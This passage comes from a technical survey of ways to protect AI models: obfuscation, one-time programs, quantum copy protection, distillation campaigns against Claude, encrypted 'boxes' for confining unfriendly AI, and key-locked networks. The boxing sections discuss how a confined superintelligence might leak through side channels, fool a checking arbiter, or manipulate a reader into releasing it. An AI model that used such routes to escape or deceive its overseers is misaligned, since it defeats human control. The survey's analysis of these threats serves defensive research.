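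This replaces the access check with a program that depends on the key, so the attacker no longer has a check to find and delete. Ordinary encryption of M would do the same with a tiny fraction of the computation, but a customer with the decryption key ends up with a readable M. With iO, the seller could instead grant permission for one input at a time, as Cheng and colleagues want to do, and M would remain hidden apart from the answers the customer had paid for. The proof for this version has to deal with the possible inputs one by one, and it needs stronger assumptions.

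Garg and colleagues published the first candidate construction of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) for general programs in 2013. Other cryptographers found attacks on several early candidates. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai announced a construction based on assumptions that *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) describes as long-studied and well-founded. This made it much more plausible that iO exists, but did not show that it could be efficient enough to use.

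The overhead of obfuscating a program has fallen a great deal in theory. According to the review in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one early line of constructions turned a program of size s into one whose size grew as s^10.92, and researchers reduced this to s^5 in 2014. Newer work has reached quasilinear growth, only slightly faster than the growth of the original program, but the overhead also depends on the length of a proof that the programs being compared are equivalent. Diamond iO (2025) replaces recursive encryption, a computationally demanding step, with simpler matrix operations.

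A language model with seven billion weights needs a few trillion logic gates to produce one token, assuming one multiplication of a few hundred gates for each weight. If obfuscation made the size grow as s^5, where s is the number of gates, the obfuscated model would have more than 10^60 parts, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Quasilinear growth would remove that obstacle. But these formulas leave out constant factors that can be enormous, so engineers can't use them to estimate how long the obfuscated model would take to produce a token. Nobody has demonstrated indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) on a neural network of useful size, and some researchers are instead trying cryptographic gates inside the model that need less computation.

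### One-time programs

A seller might settle for a program that customers can run only once, or a fixed number of times. Software alone can't enforce this limit, because a customer can copy the program before running it and then run the copy. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 that a very simple device, called a one-time memory, solves the problem. It holds two secret strings. The customer picks one, and the device outputs it and destroys the other.

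Everything except the one-time memories can be an ordinary file. The seller writes the program as a circuit of logic gates and gives every wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a small encrypted table. The keys for the gate's actual inputs open only one entry, which contains the key for the correct output. Cryptographers call this a garbled circuit. The seller puts the two keys for each input wire in a one-time memory. The customer commits to an input by taking one key from each memory, then opens the tables one after another until they reach the result. They can't try a different input because each memory erases the key they didn't take.

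Every run uses up a fresh set of tables. With current methods, each gate that needs a table takes about 32 bytes. The seven-billion-weight model would therefore need tens of terabytes of tables for each token, as well as a one-time memory for every bit of the input. Supplying all this for every run might be practical for a routine that signs a bank transfer, but not for a chatbot.

*Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) notes that hardware tokens are difficult to build and have had security vulnerabilities. Much recent research tries to replace them, at least partly, with quantum physics. *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) explains why quantum physics alone isn't enough. If a quantum program always gives the same answer to the same input, reading the answer hardly disturbs the program, so the customer can run the computation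 backwards and start again with another input.

*Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* gets around this by combining a chip that keeps no record of past use with quantum states that get used up. The construction is secure only if the attacker cannot send quantum queries to the chip. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* instead assumes that attackers can perform only a limited number of consecutive quantum steps between queries. The result closest to a commercial licence is in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026), which describes programs that work only k times and that their owner can pass on to someone else. The size of the quantum token depends on the length of the program's code, not on how long the program runs.

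### Quantum copy protection

Nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed using this fact to make programs that customers can run as often as they like but can't copy. *Less is More* (2025) credits him with the first definition and describes how the seller turns a function f into a quantum state, which the customer uses to compute f(x) for any input x.

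In the usual security test, a pirate gets one copy of the program, makes whatever they can from it, and divides the result between two accomplices, who may not communicate afterwards. Both accomplices must then compute the program's function f on inputs they haven't seen before. One can always succeed by taking the original, so the scheme is secure if they can't both succeed noticeably more often than they would if one had the original and the other guessed. *More is Less* (2026) uses a more general test, in which a pirate with k copies must not be able to produce k + 1 working programs.

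In 2020, Ananth and La Placa proposed secure software leasing, a more modest goal than copy protection. The customer returns the quantum program at the end of the lease, the seller checks it, and the customer should then be unable to run the program in the normal way. Using an argument related to that of Barak and colleagues, they proved under standard assumptions that even leasing is impossible for some functions that nobody can learn from queries. Because copy protection would also make leasing possible, no method can copy-protect every such function either.

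Researchers have therefore concentrated on particular types of function. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) covers a class of cryptographic functions, assuming that iO exists. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) considers accomplices who receive related inputs instead of independent ones. A third difficulty is that customers may not be able to preserve a quantum state for years. *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (2025) proposes schemes that need no long-term quantum storage and require only an ordinary computer for the seller. However, these schemes rely on an idealised black box that someone would have to build.

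Customers would still need quantum computers that could run the protected program reliably, and no available machine comes close to doing this for a large neural network. Many of the schemes also need a form of iO that withstands quantum attack. The construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai doesn't qualify, because its security relies partly on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

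### Learning a function from its answers

Copy protection of any kind is useless for a function that customers can learn by using it, such as the dongle routine that converts inches to millimetres. For any function f(x) = ax + b with a and b secret, a customer can work out both numbers from the answers f(0) = b and f(1) = a + b. The customer can then write an equivalent program without copying the original, so keeping the original in a sealed chip or an uncopyable quantum state doesn't help. This is why *More is Less* defines its copy protection only for unlearnable functions. Barak and colleagues point out that learnable functions are easy to obfuscate, because the seller can publish the program that a customer would have worked out anyway.

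The functions in the positive results are at the other extreme. Their answers look random to anyone without the key, so seeing a million of them doesn't help to predict the next. A language model's answers are valuable because they follow patterns, which another model can learn through training. As far as anyone knows, nobody can reproduce a large model exactly from a feasible number of answers, but a competitor only needs a model that writes equally good software, even if it produces slightly different code. The answers are excellent data for training one.

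### Distillation on an industrial scale

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, as ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* recounts. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has since published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

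The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) were much higher. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the numbers for each company.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
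| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (June and July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek* puts the September total at almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, about twelve times the February figure, though better detection may explain some of the increase. The account counts are also hard to reconcile. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts and made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September report mentions only about 3,500 accounts for a partly overlapping period.

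Some of this traffic was not strictly distillation. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six Chinese companies and accuse them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

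These allegations may well be broadly right, but outsiders can't check them against the companies' logs. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, though not by mid-2025. ITPro reports that China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

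Distillation is cheap compared with training a model from scratch. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged a thousand tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, the data would have cost less than $4 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI say companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, so they may pay less for the data, though they still have to pay to train the new model.

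Sellers can respond by controlling the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut distillers' data collection by about 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning transcripts, which are more useful for training than the final answers, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* explains. Automatic classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic bans persistent offenders or limits their use. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* cites a false positive rate of less than 0.1%, which could still mean up to a thousand wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones.

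The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Providers can also switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Both measures would leave a wrongly suspected customer with worse answers and no explanation. They also can't recover answers that have already been sent. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations other people had through legitimate accounts.

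### How close the copies come

In January 2025, DeepSeek published test results for R1 and for smaller models distilled from it. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition. A much smaller model with 32 billion weights, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, solved 72.6%. On a set of programming problems, R1 scored 65.9% and the smaller model scored 57.2%. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning and started from a capable Alibaba model, so these figures don't show what someone distilling a model covertly could achieve with a weaker starting model or with only the final answers.

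We lack comparable measurements for the disputed models. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's 2025 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were not quite as capable as the best American models but came close at far lower cost. Even if this is right, we can't tell how much of their capability came from distillation, because these companies also employ skilled researchers and train on other data. A copy can also be close to the original in one skill and far behind in another, and distillers choose which skills to target.

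Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has since cited Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as a model built with cyber capabilities extracted from American systems. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable model for cyberattacks among those with public weights. Anyone can now download it and run it without a key, whether or not any of its capabilities came from Claude.

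## Running an AI system under encryption, 2010 to today

Obfuscation would hide how a program works while letting customers read its answers. Fully homomorphic encryption hides the answers too. A computer can run an encrypted program on encrypted data, and the result stays unreadable until someone decrypts it with the secret key. The cryptographer Craig Gentry presented the first such scheme in 2009, and within about a year someone proposed using it to confine dangerous AI.

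### Christiano's box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano (2010) imagined an AI that can improve itself but might harm people. Even without a screen or a network connection, its computer would give off heat and radio waves, which a very intelligent system might find a way to exploit. Christiano wanted to use the AI's abilities without leaving it any such channel.

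The operators encrypt the AI's code and the information it needs, run the AI for a fixed time, then delete it. Its task is to write the code of a new AI that is provably safe. A checking program, which Christiano calls the arbiter, examines the encrypted code, and the operators decrypt a single bit, pass or fail. If the new AI fails, they read nothing else. If it passes, they run it under encryption and decrypt only its message.

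The argument for security is that the computer performs the same operations on encrypted data whatever program is inside. Anyone who could distinguish running the dangerous AI from running a harmless program of the same length could also tell two encrypted messages apart without the key, which would break the encryption. A commenter suggested that the AI could signal by pausing in a pattern, like Morse code. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause.

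The scheme is weakest where the operators use the key, because the machine that decrypts the answer could leak the key. Christiano suggested destroying the full key and keeping a restricted one that opens only outputs the arbiter has approved. Ordinary homomorphic encryption doesn't provide such a key, and he thought one was probably impossible on ordinary computers. He later noted that indistinguishability obfuscation would be a more natural tool but even slower. Without a restricted key, a curious operator could decrypt a rejected answer.

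The box also relies on the arbiter to recognise a safe AI. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but conceded that even defining safety formally might be as hard as the original problem. The arbiter doesn't need such a definition for easier tasks. For example, if the AI has to find a short program that predicts some physical measurements, the arbiter can run the program and compare its predictions with the measurements. Christiano has since written that he still considers the cryptography fine but no longer endorses the idea or finds it interesting.

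### Trask's tutorial and the encrypted kill switch

Andrew Trask, who blogs as iamtrask (2017), turned the idea into a programming tutorial with "toy-ish" example code. The code trains a small neural network on unencrypted data while keeping the network's weights encrypted throughout. Trask expected this to make the network useless to thieves. Its predictions would also be encrypted, so the key holder could decrypt them one at a time or decrypt the whole network.

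An encrypted AI processes its inputs just as it would without encryption, so Trask's suggestion that the outside world would look encrypted to it is misleading. The network in the tutorial learns from readable data, and with public-key encryption, anyone can supply more inputs. The secret key controls only who can read the results.

A later LessWrong proposal for an "AGI kill switch" divides the key among many custodians. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A minimum number of custodians must cooperate to enter data or read an answer, and an obfuscated program combines their shares so that nobody sees the whole key. If the AI misbehaves, the custodians destroy enough shares that too few remain to use it. For example, if any five of nine shares open the system, destroying five leaves only four. This also makes stolen copies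 of the AI useless, whereas a power switch in the server room affects only the machines there.

The custodians still have to recognise misbehaviour, and every request and answer has to pass through them. The key must also be split securely. Each holder's contribution to a decryption should reveal nothing beyond the final answer, but Cho, Kim and Lee, in *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, found efficient attacks that break this guarantee in a 2018 scheme for splitting a homomorphic key.

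### Adding numbers that nobody can read

A toy scheme, adapted from one for single bits in Université Grenoble Alpes' *NTC Final exam* (2015), shows how a computer can add encrypted numbers. All calculations use remainders after division by 1009. The secret key is s = 123. To encrypt a digit m, the sender picks a random number a and a small random number r, called the noise, and sends the pair (a, b), where

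b = a·s + m + 10·r (mod 1009).

With a = 45 and r = 2, the digit 3 becomes (45, 513). With a = 70 and r = 3, the digit 4 becomes (70, 572). A computer without the key can add the pairs:

(45 + 70, 513 + 572) = (115, 76) (mod 1009).

The key holder subtracts 115 × 123, which leaves 57. The last digit, 7, is the sum of 3 and 4. The 5 in front of it is the combined noise, 2 + 3.

Without noise, anyone who knew one message and its encryption could work out s with simple algebra. In this example they could also try every possible s, but real schemes use long lists of numbers instead of a single s and a. However, the method works only while the key holder's leftover number stays below 1009, so the noise must stay below about 100. Adding twenty results as noisy as this one would reach that limit.

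Multiplication reaches that limit much sooner. The leftovers for the original two digits are 23 and 34, and their product is 782. The last digit, 2, is correct, since 3 × 4 = 12, but the noise has grown to 78. Multiplying by 34 again gives 26,588, whose remainder is 354, so the key holder reads 4 instead of the correct digit, 8.

Practical schemes use far larger numbers and shrink the noise after each multiplication, but each multiplication still uses up part of a fixed budget. How much of the budget a computation uses depends on its multiplicative depth, which *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the largest number of multiplications that have to happen one after another. When the budget runs out, the computer has to refresh the data by "bootstrapping". Gentry's idea was to run the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, which produces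 a fresh encryption of the same data. *FESC* (2026) notes that bootstrapping is slow and adds a small error in CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted language models use.

A language model needs many refreshes because its layers run one after another. CKKS can also only add and multiply, so programmers have to replace other functions, such as exponentials, with long polynomials. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a Meta model with eight billion weights and 32 layers. After careful tuning, the polynomials alone had a total depth of 1,290, against a budget of 37. Each polynomial is accurate only within a certain range, so a few unusually large values inside the model can increase the total amount of computation.

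### Encrypting the prompt or the weights

Most research on encrypted language models aims to keep users' prompts private from the company that runs the model, which is a different goal from Christiano's. The user holds the key, and the company's server uses readable weights, as in *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025). Fan and colleagues state that their system doesn't protect the weights, so a thief who breaks into the server gets a working model. The company also can't see what people are using the model for, so it has less control than it would over an ordinary chatbot.

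A box for the AI itself has to encrypt the weights as well. This slows the computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Fan and colleagues spent 5.32 seconds on multiplications by readable weights in one layer of the model, and encrypting the weights would make all of those multiplications the slower kind.

Memory is another obstacle. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a study of encrypted text generation, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and can take up about 29 megabytes. That is nearly 900 bytes per number, compared with two for an ordinary unencrypted weight. Eight billion encrypted weights could therefore need up to seven terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes.

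### How slow encrypted language models are

Running a model under encryption is very slow, even when its weights are readable. The table shows how long Llama 3 8B takes to process a prompt of 128 tokens, which is less than a page of text. THOR is a 2025 method that Fan and colleagues adapted to this model for comparison, and Sylph is another recent system. The H100 and RTX PRO 6000 are Nvidia graphics processors.

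| System | Processor | Time on one | Time on eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, adapted by Fan and colleagues | H100 | 1,651.9 s | – |
| Fan and colleagues | H100 | 366.4 s | – |
| You and colleagues | H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| Sylph | RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s | 20 s |
| You and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |

For comparison, an H100 can read 16 gigabytes of unencrypted weights from its memory in about five milliseconds, and processing such a short prompt shouldn't take much longer. Encryption therefore makes the model very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower on one processor.

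These times cover only reading the prompt. The model then needs another pass for each token of its answer. *Cachemir* saves work by keeping encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, but if each pass took 20 seconds, a 300-token answer would still take 100 minutes.

The technology is improving quickly. THOR took a reported 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a much smaller and older language model, on one Nvidia A100. A 2026 system by You and colleagues runs the same model on one A100 in 24.6 seconds, and the improvement came from software.

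### Is the cost prohibitive?

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, an essay on LessWrong, sets out the case against boxes like Christiano's. It mentions slowdowns of up to a million times and argues that training an advanced model this way is unrealistic. It also argues that specialised chips would provide only limited help, because encryption greatly increases the number of operations, on top of any inefficiency in how existing chips perform them.

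The essay's argument about training is convincing. At a slowdown of 10,000, the $78 million training run that RAND cites for GPT-4 would cost $780 billion, and that slowdown comes from systems that leave the weights unencrypted. A developer could train the model normally and encrypt it afterwards, but then a dangerous system would already have run without encryption. However, the essay's formula overstates how fast the computation grows, because it doubles the amount with every additional sequential step. With bootstrapping, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If it doubled each time, nobody could have run a model with a depth of more than a thousand under encryption.

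In the comments on his post, Christiano guessed that the methods of 2010 would make a program a couple of billion times slower, and that determined researchers might reduce the slowdown to about 100 times. Today's systems fall between those figures. Even a 100-fold slowdown would make a box far too expensive for a commercial chatbot, though perhaps not for a single question of great importance.

Lysandre Terrisse's *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) proposed avoiding most of the slowdown with a quantum encryption scheme. The scheme was supposed to make programs at most three times slower and stay secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. About four months later, Terrisse found that it leaks information. One of its basic operations flips a bit only if another, hidden bit is 1, so an observer could learn the hidden bit by checking whether the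 encrypted data had changed. Terrisse's partial repair splits the key and the encrypted data between two people who must not communicate, but it handles only some of the operations that general programs need. The plan would also need far larger quantum computers than anyone has built.

In 2026, a commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* suggested another method, secure multi-party computation. The operators split every bit of the AI into random-looking pieces and put them on separate machines, so that no machine can read the data alone. This avoids the noise and bootstrapping of homomorphic encryption, and the commenter expects it to be orders of magnitude faster. But the machines must exchange messages throughout the computation. Fan and colleagues point out that such systems transmit large amounts of data and depend on the participants not colluding. Operators who pooled their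 pieces could read the complete AI.

### Getting an answer out safely

An AI whose output nobody ever decrypts is harmless but useless. Terrisse accepts this and would rather nobody ran a superintelligence at all. The plan was meant to make one less dangerous if someone did. Getting useful work from the AI requires letting some information out, and the more its users let out, the less the encryption protects them.

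An AI's decrypted answer could manipulate whoever reads it. Terrisse considers 65,536 bits, or about 8,000 characters of text, more than enough for a superintelligence to persuade someone to release it. An answer that is a computer program is also risky because the person who asked for it will probably run it. Homomorphic encryption doesn't address either danger, since both arise after decryption.

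Christiano's defence is to decrypt only what a simple arbiter has approved. This works best for questions whose answers a machine can check, such as a mathematical proof. In that case, the operators may need to learn only that a proof exists. He rejected letting the AI write a textbook for people to read.

The AI might still find a flaw in the arbiter and get a bad answer approved. One commenter proposed using several arbiters. If two independent arbiters each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw the AI can exploit, it has a 25% chance of being able to fool both. Another commenter objected that nobody could be confident the flaws were independent, which seems right if the same people, with the same blind spots, wrote both programs. An arbiter simple enough for people to prove correct would be more reassuring.

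None of this suits AI agents, which send emails, edit files and operate other programs all day. Each action requires decrypting an output, and most have no correct answer that an arbiter could check. An agent in Christiano's box would either lose most of its usefulness or need so many outputs approved that the box would hardly limit it.

### Competitors without a box

An encrypted box restrains only the developers who choose to use it. A developer who accepts a 10,000-fold slowdown competes with others who run their systems at full speed, and a commercial laboratory would find it hard to justify even a tenfold increase in computing costs.

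Christiano acknowledged that other people might run the same AI outside the box. He hoped that the AI's creators could use it to solve the safety problem before many others knew it existed. Terrisse wanted to make the box free and widely available, so that using it would become normal before anyone could build a superintelligence. Christiano's plan depends on a head start and Terrisse's on goodwill, and neither constrains a developer who refuses to use the box.

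Efficient homomorphic encryption could make this problem worse. Terrisse worried that it would let someone train a dangerous system on rented cloud computers without the cloud company being able to tell. Homomorphic encryption is too slow today to do this for a large model, but a breakthrough that made Christiano's box practical would also make secret training practical.

### What stolen encrypted weights are worth

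Someone who steals homomorphically encrypted weights may also get the public material needed to compute with them. They can then run the model and even train it further, but without the secret key they cannot read its answers or see whether it has improved. The stolen weights have no practical use unless the thief later gets the key or someone breaks the encryption, although storing them until then costs little.

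Ordinary encryption protects a stored file as well as homomorphic encryption does and requires almost no computation. Homomorphic encryption adds protection only against someone who can read the server's memory while the model runs.

This protection fails if the key holder decrypts whatever people send. A thief could run the stolen model and submit its answers for decryption as if they came from the official copy. The thief could also submit the encrypted weights, because an encrypted weight looks like an encrypted answer. With many homomorphic schemes, an attacker who can get any ciphertext decrypted can also recover the secret key. The key holder therefore must verify that each ciphertext comes from an approved computation before decrypting it.

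## Keys built into a model's weights, 2018 to today

Homomorphic encryption keeps weights unreadable while a model runs, but it makes the model thousands of times slower. As a faster alternative, researchers since about 2018 have tried to build neural networks that run at close to normal speed on ordinary hardware but give useless answers to anyone without a key. In one of the first proposals, Mingliang Chen and Min Wu of the University of Maryland trained image classifiers to work only on pictures that the user had first altered with a secret transformation.

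Most tests of these locks use small image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. The usual datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), each with ten categories, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Random guessing gets 10% right on the first three and 1% on CIFAR-100. Designers usually count a lock as a success if accuracy without the key falls to that level. Such low accuracy shows that the locked model is broken, but it is a poor guide to how hard the model would be for a thief to repair.

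### Encrypting every weight

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, start with a finished model and replace each weight w with

w′ = S(w ⊕ k).

The operation ⊕ flips the bits of w wherever the key k has a 1, and S is a public lookup table that scrambles the result. The table comes from AES, the standard cipher, as does the method of deriving a separate k for each weight from one master key. The scheme does not depend on the model's structure or training, so an owner can apply it to any network.

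Deep-Lock requires the key for every query and decrypts the weights each time, so no unlocked copy stays in memory between queries. But the weights are readable while the processor is using them, and someone who controls the machine can copy them then. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest that a security chip could hold the master key, but it would not hide the decrypted weights.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested three small networks, the largest with 1.25 million weights. With the right key, the networks were as accurate as before. With 100 randomly chosen wrong keys, they did no better on average than guessing. To simulate theft, Alam and Mukhopadhyay fine-tuned the locked networks on 10% of the training data, but accuracy stayed at chance. The same kind of attack had reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10 against HPNN, an earlier lock in which the key reverses the signs of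 some of the network's internal sums.

The failed attack is less reassuring than it looks, because a thief with 10% of MNIST, or 6,000 digits, would do better to discard the encrypted weights and train a small network from scratch, which gets well over 90% right. Deep-Lock made the stolen weights useless as a starting point, which is all that encryption can do. This protection matters much more for a model that cost millions to train than for one that anybody can retrain in minutes.

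Deep-Lock's encryption is also weaker than AES, which scrambles each block of data at least ten times. Deep-Lock scrambles each weight once, so anyone who knows some of the original weights can compute the keys that encrypted them. A thief would know some of these weights if the owner built on a public model and left part of it unchanged. If the owner derived the keys in the standard AES way, a few of them would reveal others. Encrypting the whole file with ordinary AES avoids the problem.

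### Passport layers and fixed layers

Passport layers began as a defense against forged watermarks. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed that anyone with a watermarked model can create a second watermark that the model also appears to contain. This took 50 and 100 seconds for the two watermarking methods they tested. The forgery works because the watermark doesn't affect how well the model performs, so they designed passport layers to affect performance.

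Many networks rescale their signals between layers, turning a signal x into γx + β, where γ and β are numbers learned in training. With a passport layer, the model file doesn't contain γ and β. The user computes them from a secret passport s and the weights W of the preceding layer:

γ = average(W ∗ s_γ), β = average(W ∗ s_β).

Here ∗ is convolution, the same operation the layer applies to images. A thief without the passport lacks γ and β, and a forged passport should produce the wrong values. Fan and colleagues found that random and reverse-engineered passports ruined accuracy on CIFAR-10.

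*DNNShield* (Stang, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2024) uses layers that stay fixed during training. One kind multiplies each signal by its own constant between −1 and 1, and another shifts the positions of the signals. The owner chooses these values at random before training to serve as the key, and the rest of the network learns to work with them. In a small network with multiplying layers, replacing just three of the constants cut accuracy from 69% to about 56%. In a Vision Transformer, an image model built much like a language model, replacing up to 100 constants one by one lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, although a completely random key lowered it by about 70.

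DNNShield publishes its keys because they are meant to identify the model's owner. A stolen copy only works with the keys in place, so the owner can recognise them there. Keeping the keys secret would turn the scheme into a lock, but the experiments provide little evidence of how strong that lock would be. The fine-tuning tests start with the correct keys in place, so they show that the keys survive further training but not what a thief could do without them.

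### Teaching a network to recognise its key

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, use a small pattern of bright pixels in the input picture as the key. They add the pattern to half of the training pictures and label these correctly, then give the other half wrong labels and no pattern. The network learns to classify well only when the pattern is present. They had also considered using two networks, one good and one bad, with a third to choose between them, but a thief could keep just the good one.

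They tried three kinds of wrong label: the same category for every picture, the next category in order, and a random category. The next-category method was the worst lock of the three, even though it cut accuracy on MNIST without the key to 0.11%, far below guessing. A network that labels every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 5 has still recognised the digits, so a thief only has to subtract one from each answer. Giving every picture the same label left accuracy at about 9%, but a thief can't correct those answers because they don't show which digit was in the picture.

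Random labels failed in a different way. On German traffic signs, the network still recognised about 49% of signs without the pattern, while guessing among the more than 40 kinds of sign would get only about 2% right. This is possibly because random labels gave the network no false rule to learn, so some of its real ability still showed.

The key is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees one marked picture has it. Ren and colleagues suggest tying it to a device, for instance with a distinctive scratch on a camera lens that would mark every picture the camera takes. They report no attempts to remove the lock. Password-locked language models apply the same idea to text, answering well only when the prompt contains a password.

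### Removing the most influential weights

The lock in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* needs no special training. The owner ranks the network's neurons by the total size of their weights and sets the top 5% to zero. The key is a list of the removed values and their positions. It is a piece of the model rather than a cryptographic key, and it can be large. For a model with eight billion weights, 5% is 400 million numbers, or 800 megabytes at two bytes each, not counting the positions.

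The advantage is that the owner can update the model without locking it again, by retraining only the missing 5% and sending customers the new values. On image tasks, the updated models were about as accurate as fully retrained ones, and sometimes more accurate. Results on language tasks were mixed. One model, DeBERTa, reached 66.2% on a set of tweets, compared with 74.5% after full retraining.

Three earlier locks also change or remove a small number of influential weights. AdvParams adds carefully chosen errors, NNSplitter uses a learning algorithm to choose which weights to keep secret, and CoreLocker removes whole channels. They differ from the newer scheme mainly in what happens when someone trains the locked model further.

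### A worked example with a split factor

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service*, shrink the weights of a chosen layer by a factor α. A later layer has to multiply the signal by 1/α to undo this. They split that number into two parts:

1/α = r_stored × r_key.

The model file contains r_stored but not r_key, which the owner derives from a master key with a standard cryptographic function.

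Suppose a tiny network tells cats from dogs using a single signal. It multiplies its input by a weight of 1.5 and adds 1, so a picture with an input of 2 gives a signal of 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4. A clipping step then limits the signal to between 0 and 6, which leaves 4 unchanged. The network answers "cat" if the signal is above 3 and "dog" otherwise, so it answers "cat" for this picture.

The owner now picks α = 0.25. The weight becomes 0.375, the added number becomes 0.25, and the signal falls to 0.375 × 2 + 0.25 = 1. Multiplying by 4 restores it. If the master key yields r_key = 20, the file stores r_stored = 4/20 = 0.2.

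- With the key, the signal is 1 × 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the answer is "cat".
- Without it, the signal is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the answer is "dog".

Without the key, this network outputs "dog" whatever the picture shows. Clipping limits the shrunken signal to 6, and 6 × 0.2 is 1.2, which is less than 3.

Song and colleagues also put an ordinary access check in front of the model, so the two kinds of lock can be compared directly. When they bypassed the check, a version without split factors worked normally, but the full version produced invalid output. Splitting the factors made the models only 0.33% slower, although the scheme's other disguises had already nearly doubled the running time.

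The table gives typical results for the different designs.

| Lock | Model and task | Accuracy with the key | Without it, or with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | Small network, CIFAR-10 | Same as before locking | About 10% |
| DNNShield, multiplying layers | Small network, CIFAR-10 | About 70% | About 10% |
| DNNShield, shifting layers | Small network, CIFAR-10 | About 70% | About 30% |
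| Pattern in the picture, one wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 10.2% |
| Pattern in the picture, random labels | Traffic signs | 96.3% | 49.4% |
| Top 5% removed | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 1.2% |
| Top 5% removed | BERT, four news topics | 87.2% | 25.3% |
| Split factor | ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | Invalid output |

### Repairing the model by fine-tuning

A thief can often get a working model by fine-tuning the locked one, without recovering the original weights, because most locks leave much of what the network has learned in place.

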